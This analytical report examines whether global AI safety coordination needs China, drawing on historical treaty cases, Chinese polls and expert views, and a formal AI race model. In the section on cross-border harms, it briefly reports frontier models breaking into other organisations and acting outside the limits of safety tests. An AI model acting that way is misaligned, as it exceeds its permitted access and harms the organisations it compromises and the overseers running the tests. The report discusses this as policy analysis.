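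### When Beijing asked for more than Washington would accept

In 2025 and 2026, China supported the Paris statement and the UN panel's membership, while the United States opposed both. The main obstacle to a global agreement was therefore not Chinese refusal to join Western rules, as many had feared. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety in Washington and again in Shenzhen, while Trump told the UN that America would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

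China risked little by making its proposals, because as long as Washington refuses them, Beijing gets credit without having to open its laboratories to inspectors or delay a Chinese model. The American position was also less negative in private than in public, since Bessent was proposing the incident channel in the same week that Trump attacked international control. When the Biden administration was willing to discuss shared risk thresholds in 2024, China did not sign.

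The United States would learn more about what China wants by making a more demanding offer. It could, for example, propose that both countries run the same tests for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing a model and exchange the results. China already has the agencies to run such tests, so it could not easily blame a refusal on practical difficulties. If China accepted, its officials would have to decide what to do when a Chinese model failed.

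## Historical cases: how China responded to rules on earlier technologies

Foreign governments have been asking China to accept rules on dangerous technologies since the 1960s. The records on nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, fossil fuels and human gene editing are long enough to show what China agreed to and, in most cases, whether it complied.

Past cases can show that a kind of agreement is possible and suggest what made it possible, but they can't give the odds for AI, because there are few of them and China has changed a great deal. In 1991 its economy was smaller than Spain's, so an offer that worked then might not work now. The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. Someone could cite the nuclear test ban to show that China accepts international rules, or cite the 1997 landmine ban, which China never joined, or the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, which it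 rejected, to show the opposite. China eventually accepted some rule in all four cases below, which on their own would make it look more willing than it is, so the comparison later includes two refusals.

| | Nuclear arms control | Ozone | Climate | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders wanted | Treaty membership and an end to testing | An end to CFCs | A limit on emissions | No babies from edited embryos |
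| What they offered or threatened | Isolation; cuts in Japanese aid | Money and extra time; trade limits for non-members | A matching American pledge | Disgrace for Chinese science |
| What China did | Joined in 1992; signed the test ban in 1996 | Joined in 1991 | Promised in 2014 that emissions would peak | Passed new laws from 2020 |
| Whether it complied | No confirmed test since 1996 | Mostly, but with large illegal emissions after 2012 | Ahead of schedule on clean energy | Hard to check |
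| Main channel | Concern for status | Bargaining | Domestic interests, then bargaining | Persuasion, after a domestic scandal |

### Joining the nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. China is one of the five, but for over two decades it denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly. In June 1991 France announced that it would join, which would have left China the only one of the five outside the treaty. American officials were also pressing China, and one warned his hosts that selling missiles abroad would damage relations with Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*. China agreed to join that August, during a visit by Japan's prime minister (Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*), and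 became a member in March 1992.

China gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognised it as a nuclear power, set no limit on how many weapons it could have, and made it harder for neighbours such as Japan and South Korea to build their own. China was also trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. It likewise gave up little in 2024 when it promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

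The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty required a much greater military sacrifice from China. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave American weapons designers with far more data than their Chinese counterparts. Gill and Medeiros describe it in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. The military and its scientists had deep reservations.

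By then the other four recognised nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing, and after France's last test in January 1996 China was the only country still doing so. Central Asian governments near the test site protested, and a former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had also "exerted great pressure". Japan froze its grants to China in August 1995. The freeze did not stop China from testing twice more in 1996, but Japan was also considering cutting its much larger low-interest loans. After China signed the treaty that September, the two governments began negotiating new loans of about $5.3 billion.

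### Status or self-interest?

The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thinks that taking part in international institutions changed how Chinese officials behaved. Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), studied Chinese diplomats in four arms control and security forums between 1980 and 2000, and distinguished three processes:

- **Mimicking** is copying what other members do in an unfamiliar setting, before working out whether it is useful.
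- **Social influence** is cooperating to win praise or avoid disgrace, without any change of mind about the rule itself.
- **Persuasion** is coming to believe that the rule is right.

Mimicking and persuasion resemble two of the channels through which Western AI policy might reach China. Social influence is different because it works without anyone threatening China, paying it or convincing it of anything, as long as its government cares what others think of it.

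In one small case, foreign praise seems to have encouraged China to expand its defence white papers, though they gave away few secrets. An Asian security forum urged its members in August 1995 to publish statements of their defence policy, and China issued a paper on arms control about three months later. It contained little new information, but foreign governments welcomed it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected. Many Chinese diplomats then called for a fuller paper, which appeared in 1998.

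The test ban is a stricter check on the theory, because signing meant giving up a military advantage. A rival explanation is that China signed once it no longer needed to test. The Acronym Institute reports that China prevented the talks from finishing before 1996 because it wanted to continue testing. China held its last test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before signing. An opinion writer in The Japan Times (1999) assumed that China had foreseen a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary.

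Self-interest explains well when China stopped testing, but less well why it signed the treaty. Its weapons scientists would have had little reason for misgivings if they already had everything they needed, and China could have finished its tests and stayed out of the treaty, as India did. Most plausibly, the scientists' needs determined when China stopped, and its isolation made it sign.

Johnston's evidence has weaknesses. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book, Olson (2012) points out that the book relies largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001. Officials have reasons to tell a foreign scholar that they care about international norms. Olson also asks how far Chinese thinking has changed since then. That question matters even more now because China, a newcomer seeking acceptance in the 1990s, now founds its own institutions.

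### What the United States got by bargaining

American negotiators used threats and rewards to try to stop China from helping Iran with nuclear technology and missiles. This largely worked for nuclear trade. The Clinton administration offered to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, and in October 1997 China promised in writing not to give Iran any new nuclear assistance. It also dropped plans to build a uranium plant and two reactors there. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders had done this mainly to improve relations with Washington, since China could already get reactor technology from France, Russia and Canada.

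The missile promises were weaker. China agreed to follow the 1987 guidelines of a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but it did not accept the group's detailed list of components. Chinese companies kept helping Iran with a missile that had a range of 180 kilometres, and some of the equipment could also have helped Iran build longer-range missiles. In November 2000 the United States waived sanctions and agreed to consider new satellite exports in return for another missile pledge (Congressional Research Service (2002)).

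An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If it applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a developer could stay just below the threshold or make a smaller model more dangerous by other means. This behavior isn't unique to China. Nvidia did much the same with American chip rules when it designed the H20.

### The limits China refused

Neither treaty stopped China from building more weapons. Researchers estimate that it now has about 620 nuclear warheads, roughly twice as many as in 2020. American officials have said they suspect China of conducting secret low-yield tests, but the public evidence is inconclusive. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban.

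China has consistently refused to negotiate limits on the number of its nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988, as cuts became more likely, it was asking for "drastic" reductions instead. Both rivals still have several thousand warheads, so Chinese leaders can argue that a limit now would make their inferiority permanent. The change in China's condition suggests that they also wanted to avoid committing themselves.

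### Ozone: payment, compliance and cheating

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to phase out CFCs, but China stayed out because it wanted to bring refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and did not want to pay extra for substitutes.

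In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' additional costs. Those countries also had ten more years to comply, while any that stayed out faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals. China joined in 1991. It eventually received more money than any other country and ended most CFC production in 2007, ahead of its 2010 deadline. This is the clearest case of bargaining among the four, because China asked for a specific payment and joined soon after the members offered it.

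Emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, rose worldwide from 2013, when they should have been falling, because someone was breaking the rules. Scientists traced much of the increase using air samples from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The monitoring stations there usually measure a steady background level, which jumps when the wind brings polluted air. The scientists used weather models to work out where the air had been before each jump, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fitted the measurements.

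In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The region's emissions had roughly doubled, and the increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Old foam, which leaks CFC-11 for decades, was unlikely to explain so large an increase, so factories had probably made more of the gas. Journalists and environmental investigators had already found Chinese foam manufacturers using it.

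By 2019, the region's CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, to 5,000, slightly below the level before the breach. Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. Public exposure very probably helped reduce emissions, although measurements of related gases suggest that production may have started to fall in 2017, a year before the story became public. Foam made during the breach may hold up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11, which will keep leaking.

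Small factories could save money by using a banned chemical, and officials either missed it or ignored it, so the episode does not show that Beijing deliberately broke its promise. The remedy depended on foreigners who could detect the breach without China's permission, and even they took several years to do so. An article in The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the world's monitoring network and called for more stations. China has since gained better measurements of its own. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites in Zhejiang province that were more sensitive than Gosan to the region's emissions of a related chemical.

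### Climate: a promise that suited China

For two decades China insisted that rich countries had caused global warming and should cut their emissions first. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009 it offered to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, but would not accept a binding limit on the total. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (November 2014), it agreed for the first time that its emissions would peak, around 2030. It also promised to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. In return, the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025. The Paris Agreement followed a year later.

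American diplomacy clearly affected the date and form of this promise. The joint announcement gave Xi equal billing with President Barack Obama. It also referred to countries' different responsibilities, which AMWA, an association of American water agencies, called a nod to China's concern that developing countries should not have the same obligations as rich ones. The Paris Agreement let every government set its own target and had no penalties for missing it.

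But China had strong domestic reasons to burn less coal. Severe smog in Beijing in January 2013 had angered the public, and a national plan against air pollution followed that September, 14 months before the announcement. The White House itself expected China to meet its target because of economic reform, pollution plans and Xi's energy policy. Chinese officials also used the foreign commitment at home. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015) cites an interview with Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, under a headline saying that climate targets promote reform.

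Smog is only part of the explanation, since a filter on a power station removes soot but not carbon dioxide. China's industrial ambitions explain much of the rest. It was already a leading maker of solar panels and gained when the world bought more of them.

Experts disagreed about how much China had conceded. Lynn Price of Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, thought the 2030 peak was relatively ambitious and went beyond business as usual. Carbon Brief (2014) found the clean-energy promise less impressive, and later events support that view. The promise required 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of zero-emission power by 2030, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank, and China passed 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar alone in 2024. Its emissions still grew for most of the decade after the announcement, which the 2030 peak target allowed.

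American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is a better test of why China stayed in it. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, China remained, and in 2020 Xi also pledged to reach carbon neutrality before 2060. If China had made its 2014 promise mainly in exchange for American cuts, it could have withdrawn that promise after Trump's announcement. The bargain probably led China to commit earlier and more publicly than it would have alone, while domestic interests kept the policy going.

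### Gene editing: a scandal that changed the law

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Most scientists thought this far too risky, because the technique can cause unintended changes and the girls could pass them on to their children.

Chinese and foreign scientists condemned He Jiankui almost at once. Several prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium, and leading Chinese ethicists published proposals in *Nature* for reforming their country's oversight. *Human genome editing* reports that a Shenzhen court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. The charge was practising medicine without a licence. China's 2003 ethical guidelines already prohibited what he had done but set no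 specific punishment.

China quickly introduced new rules after the gene-editing scandal. The civil code of May 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not endanger health or violate ethics. A criminal law amendment, in force from March 2021, made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The scandal also helped lead to the creation of a national committee on the ethics of science, which now advises on AI as well as medicine and the life sciences.

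In 2015 a Chinese team edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies, and many Western scientists objected. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) recounts that Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the work because nobody meant to start a pregnancy. China did not ban such research, and Western scientists later became more open to it. The criticism in 2018, however, led to new laws because Chinese experts shared it. Many of them would have demanded reform without foreign criticism, though the international disgrace must have made officials more willing to listen.

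China gave up very little by banning heritable editing, since no country officially permitted it, and kept the profitable parts of the field. In 2024 official guidelines called any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but described conditions under which China might one day allow it. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) forbids trials of technologies that other laws prohibit or that raise significant ethical issues. It has been in force since May 2026, and it also lets some other new therapies reach patients without ordinary drug registration, as Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains.

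Compliance is hard to judge. In He Jiankui's case, the institutional ethics committee had not followed the rules, and the world learned of the gene-edited babies largely because he wanted credit for them. A scientist who kept quiet might have gone undetected for years.

### Which conditions recur

China has four plausible reasons to accept a rule and keep it: the rule benefits China domestically, it gives China equal status, it comes with payment, and breaches can be detected. The table compares these reasons across the cases. It also includes two rules China refused, the landmine ban and limits on warhead numbers. The ratings are rough judgements.

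| Rule | Benefit at home | Terms for China | Payment or technology | Detectable breaches | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Some | Privileged | None directly | Partly | Joined |
| Test ban | Little | Same as others | Japanese aid resumed | Yes, except very small tests | Signed |
| Montreal Protocol | Some | Easier than for rich countries | Yes | Yes, after several years | Joined |
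| Paris Agreement | Large | Chose its own target | Little | Partly | Joined |
| Ban on edited babies | Some | Same as others | None | Poorly | Adopted |
| Landmine ban | Little | Same as others | None | Partly | Refused |
| Warhead limits | Little | Would keep China behind | None | Mostly | Refused |

Payment clearly mattered in getting China to accept the ozone rules, but China accepted other rules without it. Detection seems to matter more for compliance than for acceptance. China agreed both to rules whose breaches were easy to detect and to rules that were hard to police, but detection exposed the cheating in the ozone case.

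"Equal status" is slightly misleading, because China did not insist on equality when it accepted privileged terms as a nuclear power and easier terms as a developing country. It also signed a test ban that formally treated all countries alike but preserved an American advantage.

China signed the test ban but refused to sign the landmine ban, although the two look similar in the table. Japanese aid may explain part of the difference, but China's isolation over testing probably explains more. In 1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, Russia and India also stayed out of the landmine ban.

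### Which conditions hold for AI

How much an AI rule would benefit China domestically depends on the rule. China shares other countries' interest in preventing AI-assisted terrorism and accidents, but a limit on how capable its models may become would conflict with its plans for economic growth. There is also no AI equivalent yet of Beijing's smog, which millions of people could see and smell.

China is not isolated on AI either. The Trump administration rejects international regulation, so a Chinese refusal to accept strict limits attracts little attention. If the United States and its allies all adopted the same binding test for dangerous models, China would be closer to its position in 1996. An agreement that preserved the current ranking, for example by letting American companies train larger models than Chinese ones, would more closely resemble the warhead limits China has always refused.

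China is much richer now, so a fund like the one for ozone would tempt it less. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer instead, though Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 suggests the offer would have to be large.

The greatest difference between AI and the older cases is that AI development is harder to detect. CFC-11 drifted to a Korean island, and seismometers can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. Training a model produces no such signal. Foreigners can test an open-weight model after its release, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally. Checking compliance with an agreement on unreleased models would therefore require China's cooperation or information about its chips and data centres.

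Frontier AI might be easier to supervise within China than ozone-depleting chemicals were. Foam makers were small and scattered, while only a few companies can train the most capable models, and most of those companies already submit products to the CAC for testing. People who download and alter those models are more like the foam makers, since they are numerous and mostly unknown to the regulator.

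China was also slow to accept rules in the older cases. It joined the NPT 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and promised that its emissions would peak 22 years after the UN climate convention. But it changed its gene-editing law within 28 months of He Jiankui's announcement, because the harm happened in China and Chinese experts already agreed on what was wrong. A serious AI accident in China could lead to new rules just as quickly, though too late to prevent that accident.

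## Surveys and interviews: what people in China think about AI risk

Foreign criticism of Chinese gene editing had more effect in 2018 than in 2015, largely because by then Chinese experts agreed with it. Arguments about AI safety may also work only if their Chinese audience already shares some of the concern. Polls suggest that the Chinese public is fairly relaxed about AI, but several of the country's most prominent scientists are not. The scientists probably influence policy more than the public does, since some of them advise the government and citizens cannot vote the Party out.

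### Optimism and worry in the polls

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is among the most detailed recent polls that include China. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including about 1,000 in mainland China, online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The table compares China with the United States and Germany.

| | China | United States | Germany |
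|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 68% | 41% | 32% |
| Average worry about AI (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Benefits outweigh risks (average agreement, 1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| AI regulation is needed | 63% | 72% | 71% |
| Current laws and safeguards are enough | 69% | 29% | 33% |

More than 80% of Chinese respondents felt at least moderately optimistic about AI, and 43% felt at least moderately worried. In advanced economies, an average of 61% were optimistic and 64% were worried.

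According to a summary of the Chinese results, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The American figures were 75% and 45%, according to TechRepublic's *State of AI in America*. Chinese and American respondents therefore differed much less on whether AI has risks than on whether those risks outweigh its benefits.

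The researchers had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the second poll, average worry had fallen in China, from 2.6 to 2.4, and risen in the other 16 countries. But Chinese respondents rated AI as slightly less trustworthy than before. They may have learned its faults by using it and found them annoying rather than frightening. The second poll ended days before DeepSeek released its R1 model, so its results don't reflect any change in mood that followed.

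The polling company Ipsos found similar optimism when it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. It supplied the Chinese results separately to Stanford HAI, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about products and services that use AI, and fewer than half in each country said such products made them nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. In Ipsos's 2024 poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said these products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

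Neither poll measures concern about frontier AI well. A question about "products and services" probably makes people think of phone apps. The Melbourne researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general. They asked mostly about familiar risks, such as job losses, misinformation and loss of privacy. Someone could like a chatbot, trust a hospital's diagnostic software and still fear a system that its developers could not shut down.

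### What the public wants from regulation

In China, 63% of respondents said AI needed regulation and 69% thought the existing safeguards were enough, so at least 32% must have held both views. When these people said AI needed regulation, they probably meant that they approved of the rules China already has. Americans were much more likely to want new rules.

Chinese respondents were also the most likely to know of a law or policy on AI, at 49% compared with 17% across all the countries. This is plausible, given that China has issued several binding rules on AI and requires visible labels on AI-generated content.

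At least 60% of respondents in every country, including China, wanted international laws on AI. The Chinese public would therefore probably not object to an international agreement in principle. But the survey question did not include any drawbacks, and support might fall if the agreement delayed Chinese models or let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Foreigners have little confidence in China as a regulator of AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the American pollster Pew, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This is an obstacle to Beijing's plans to lead global AI governance, although governments in developing countries may care more about cheap models and training than about their citizens' opinion of China.

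### Who answered, and how freely

The Chinese sample was far better educated than the population. In the Melbourne poll, 76% of Chinese respondents had a university degree, whereas China's 2020 census found that about 15% of the population had any higher education. The sample also had fewer people over 65 than expected (10% instead of 17%) and was more urban than the country as a whole. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, so education alone is unlikely to explain Chinese optimism. However, statistical adjustments can't reveal the opinions of villagers who never join online survey panels.

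Respondents may also hide criticism of the government. Political scientists try to measure this with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell how an individual answered the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) and estimated that Chinese respondents overstated their support for the regime by about 25 percentage points when asked directly.

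AI safeguards are a less dangerous subject than the regime itself, so the exaggeration should be smaller. Even if caution accounted for 25 points of the 69% who called the safeguards sufficient, the remaining 44% would still be well above the American 29%. The poll is reasonable evidence that educated, urban Chinese people are more satisfied with AI regulation than Americans, though the true gap may be smaller than it looks.

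Some survey questions mean different things in different countries. In China, 58% of respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, but China has no competitive national elections. Respondents may have been thinking of other countries or simply agreeing that manipulation is bad. Small changes in wording also matter. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Stanford's chart of the Ipsos answers on trust in one's own government leaves out China, where caution about criticizing the government would be most likely to distort the answers.

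### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers contain much less evidence about China. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied (21%). Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 28 years among researchers who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States.

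The gap is large, but the Chinese group was only part of a small sample, and a researcher with a Chinese degree may have been working in California. The survey is also old, and AI has since advanced much faster than most researchers expected. It does suggest that Chinese researchers did not dismiss very capable AI as a distant fantasy when many Americans did. However, the comparison of Chinese and American answers covered when such AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and researchers can expect it soon without fearing it. A larger 2023 survey by Grace's team had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%, but its main results combine researchers from all countries.

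### Scientists with access to leaders

Studies of individual experts offer better evidence of views on severe risks. They rely on speeches, papers and interviews, so they can show who holds a view but not how common it is. The table is based mainly on Matt Sheehan's 2024 study of changing Chinese views on AI safety.

| Scientist | Access to decision-makers | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen, Peking University | Sits on senior government advisory bodies; has lectured the Politburo on AI | Human-level AI could be catastrophic without countermeasures, but is distant |
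| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | Widely respected in policy circles | Research should shift urgently towards safety |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua University | Has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | Unchecked AI could lead to human extinction |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Directs a state-backed laboratory | Research should shift urgently towards safety |

Of the four, Gao has had the most direct access to the Party's top leaders. As of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, where those leaders hear from an expert. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on how an AI system might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". At Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2024, however, Gao described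 human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for urgent action. Leaders could have found scientific support there for either waiting or acting.

Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. Company executives dominate the American debate, whereas academics fill China's advisory bodies and Chinese executives are less eager to speak out. This gives foreign scientists an opening, because they can reach Chinese colleagues through ordinary research. But much of China's safety research came from universities, and its leading AI companies published relatively little, so the people most receptive to safety arguments were often not the ones building the most capable models.

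Collections of public statements can be selective, and some of the groups that compile them are promoting a view. MIRI, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published one such collection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It includes a briefing to the UN Security Council in which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The collection is useful for finding such views but can't show how many Chinese scientists disagree. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has recorded growing Chinese work on frontier safety in its regular reviews, though it also exists to promote such work.

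Censorship affects experts differently from poll respondents. A Chinese scientist can warn about human extinction fairly safely, because Xi says AI must stay under human control. Saying that the Party's use of AI is the danger would be much riskier. A specific technical warning, such as Gao's, is therefore fairly good evidence of what its author thinks, but silence about state surveillance does not imply approval.

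### Translating *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes both polls and document studies harder to interpret. The Melbourne researchers, for example, asked whether AI systems were "safe and secure to use". They had separate translators put the Chinese version back into English to catch mistakes, but that check would not necessarily reveal whether a respondent was thinking of a dangerous machine or a stolen password.

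Context sometimes clarifies what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party's leaders issued the Third Plenum decision, a long plan for economic and social policy that called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan found the clause in a passage on public safety and disaster prevention, after food and drug safety and biosecurity. A separate section dealt with AI-generated content. The leaders therefore probably meant large-scale threats to the public, not political speech.

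They did not say which threats. An official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not the extreme risks that worry Yao. A later opinion article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, came closer to addressing those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese views are converging with theirs, and names Sheehan as someone who holds it. It argues that the two sides have fundamentally different ideas of safe AI. Both positions can be partly right. A Chinese official could fear an uncontrollable model for the same reasons as a British official, and also consider a model unsafe if it criticises the Party. The two officials could agree on a test for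 biological weapons knowledge and still define "safe AI" differently.

### From opinion to policy

Chinese leaders pay attention to public anger, as the protections for delivery workers showed, but that anger usually arises only when there is a visible victim. Polls showing public optimism about AI suggest that officials face little popular pressure to test models for loss of control. They also suggest that officials would have some room to introduce such tests. Most Chinese respondents in the Melbourne poll supported regulation, and China was not among the four countries where a majority thought there was already too much regulation.

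Experts can influence policy more directly, and the order of events is consistent with their having done so. Gao, Yao and others began discussing extreme risks around 2020, and stronger official statements followed in 2023 and 2024. However, ChatGPT appeared in between and could have alarmed scientists and officials independently. The creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association is a clearer example of expert influence. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to leading Chinese experts, but note that it faces substantial challenges at home.

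By October 2025 these concerns had reached the people who plan technical standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in a standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, so acting on the second concern could mean restraining one of China's main successes in AI.

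Worry about safety still competes with worry about falling behind. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (*anquan*), which makes security an argument for speed. Foreigners therefore have a harder time persuading Beijing to slow down for safety than to prevent accidents without losing ground. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic.

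New AI capabilities may change minds faster than arguments do. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had put AI safety back on the agenda between the US and Chinese governments. Chinese scientists had been warning about advanced AI for years, and Mythos's alarming hacking skills gave officials a concrete reason to listen.

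## Models of races and agreements: whether coordination must include China

Other governments could try to manage frontier AI without China. The argument that they would fail rests on three premises:

1. Severe harms from AI can cross borders.
2. China can build or spread AI systems that cause such harms.
3. An agreement without China would leave the harms possible, and would put the countries that restrained themselves at a disadvantage.

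If all three are true, an agreement meant to prevent these harms has to include China.

Hacking is the clearest example of a harm that crosses borders. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several cases from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. An engineered virus could spread even further. But many harms stay within one country, and the EU can regulate biased hiring software in Europe whatever China does.

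China can build or spread dangerous systems too, at least after a delay. Its released models are four to nine months behind American ones, and anyone can download many of them. K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks suggest a longer delay for some skills. The delay gives other countries time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that their own models find first. This weakens the argument that coordination must include China but doesn't defeat it.

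Whether one-sided restraint is futile depends on what it involves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that it could put a country at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. For example, if the United States refused to build a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons, they might use a similar Chinese model some months later. But an American company can make its own model safer with less demanding precautions, such as guarding it against theft or testing it for dangerous biological knowledge, even if no Chinese company does the same. The most capable models also tend to appear in the United States first, so American precautions apply while a danger is new.

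A limit on how capable AI may become, or a long pause in development, would need China's participation. Western countries can do useful work on testing, security and incident reporting without China.

### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

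A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

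*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. At this point, a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
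|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

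When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. Both sides of the argument over China can use this formula. Withholding chips from China could widen the American lead and allow more precautions. But if the same policy doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer.

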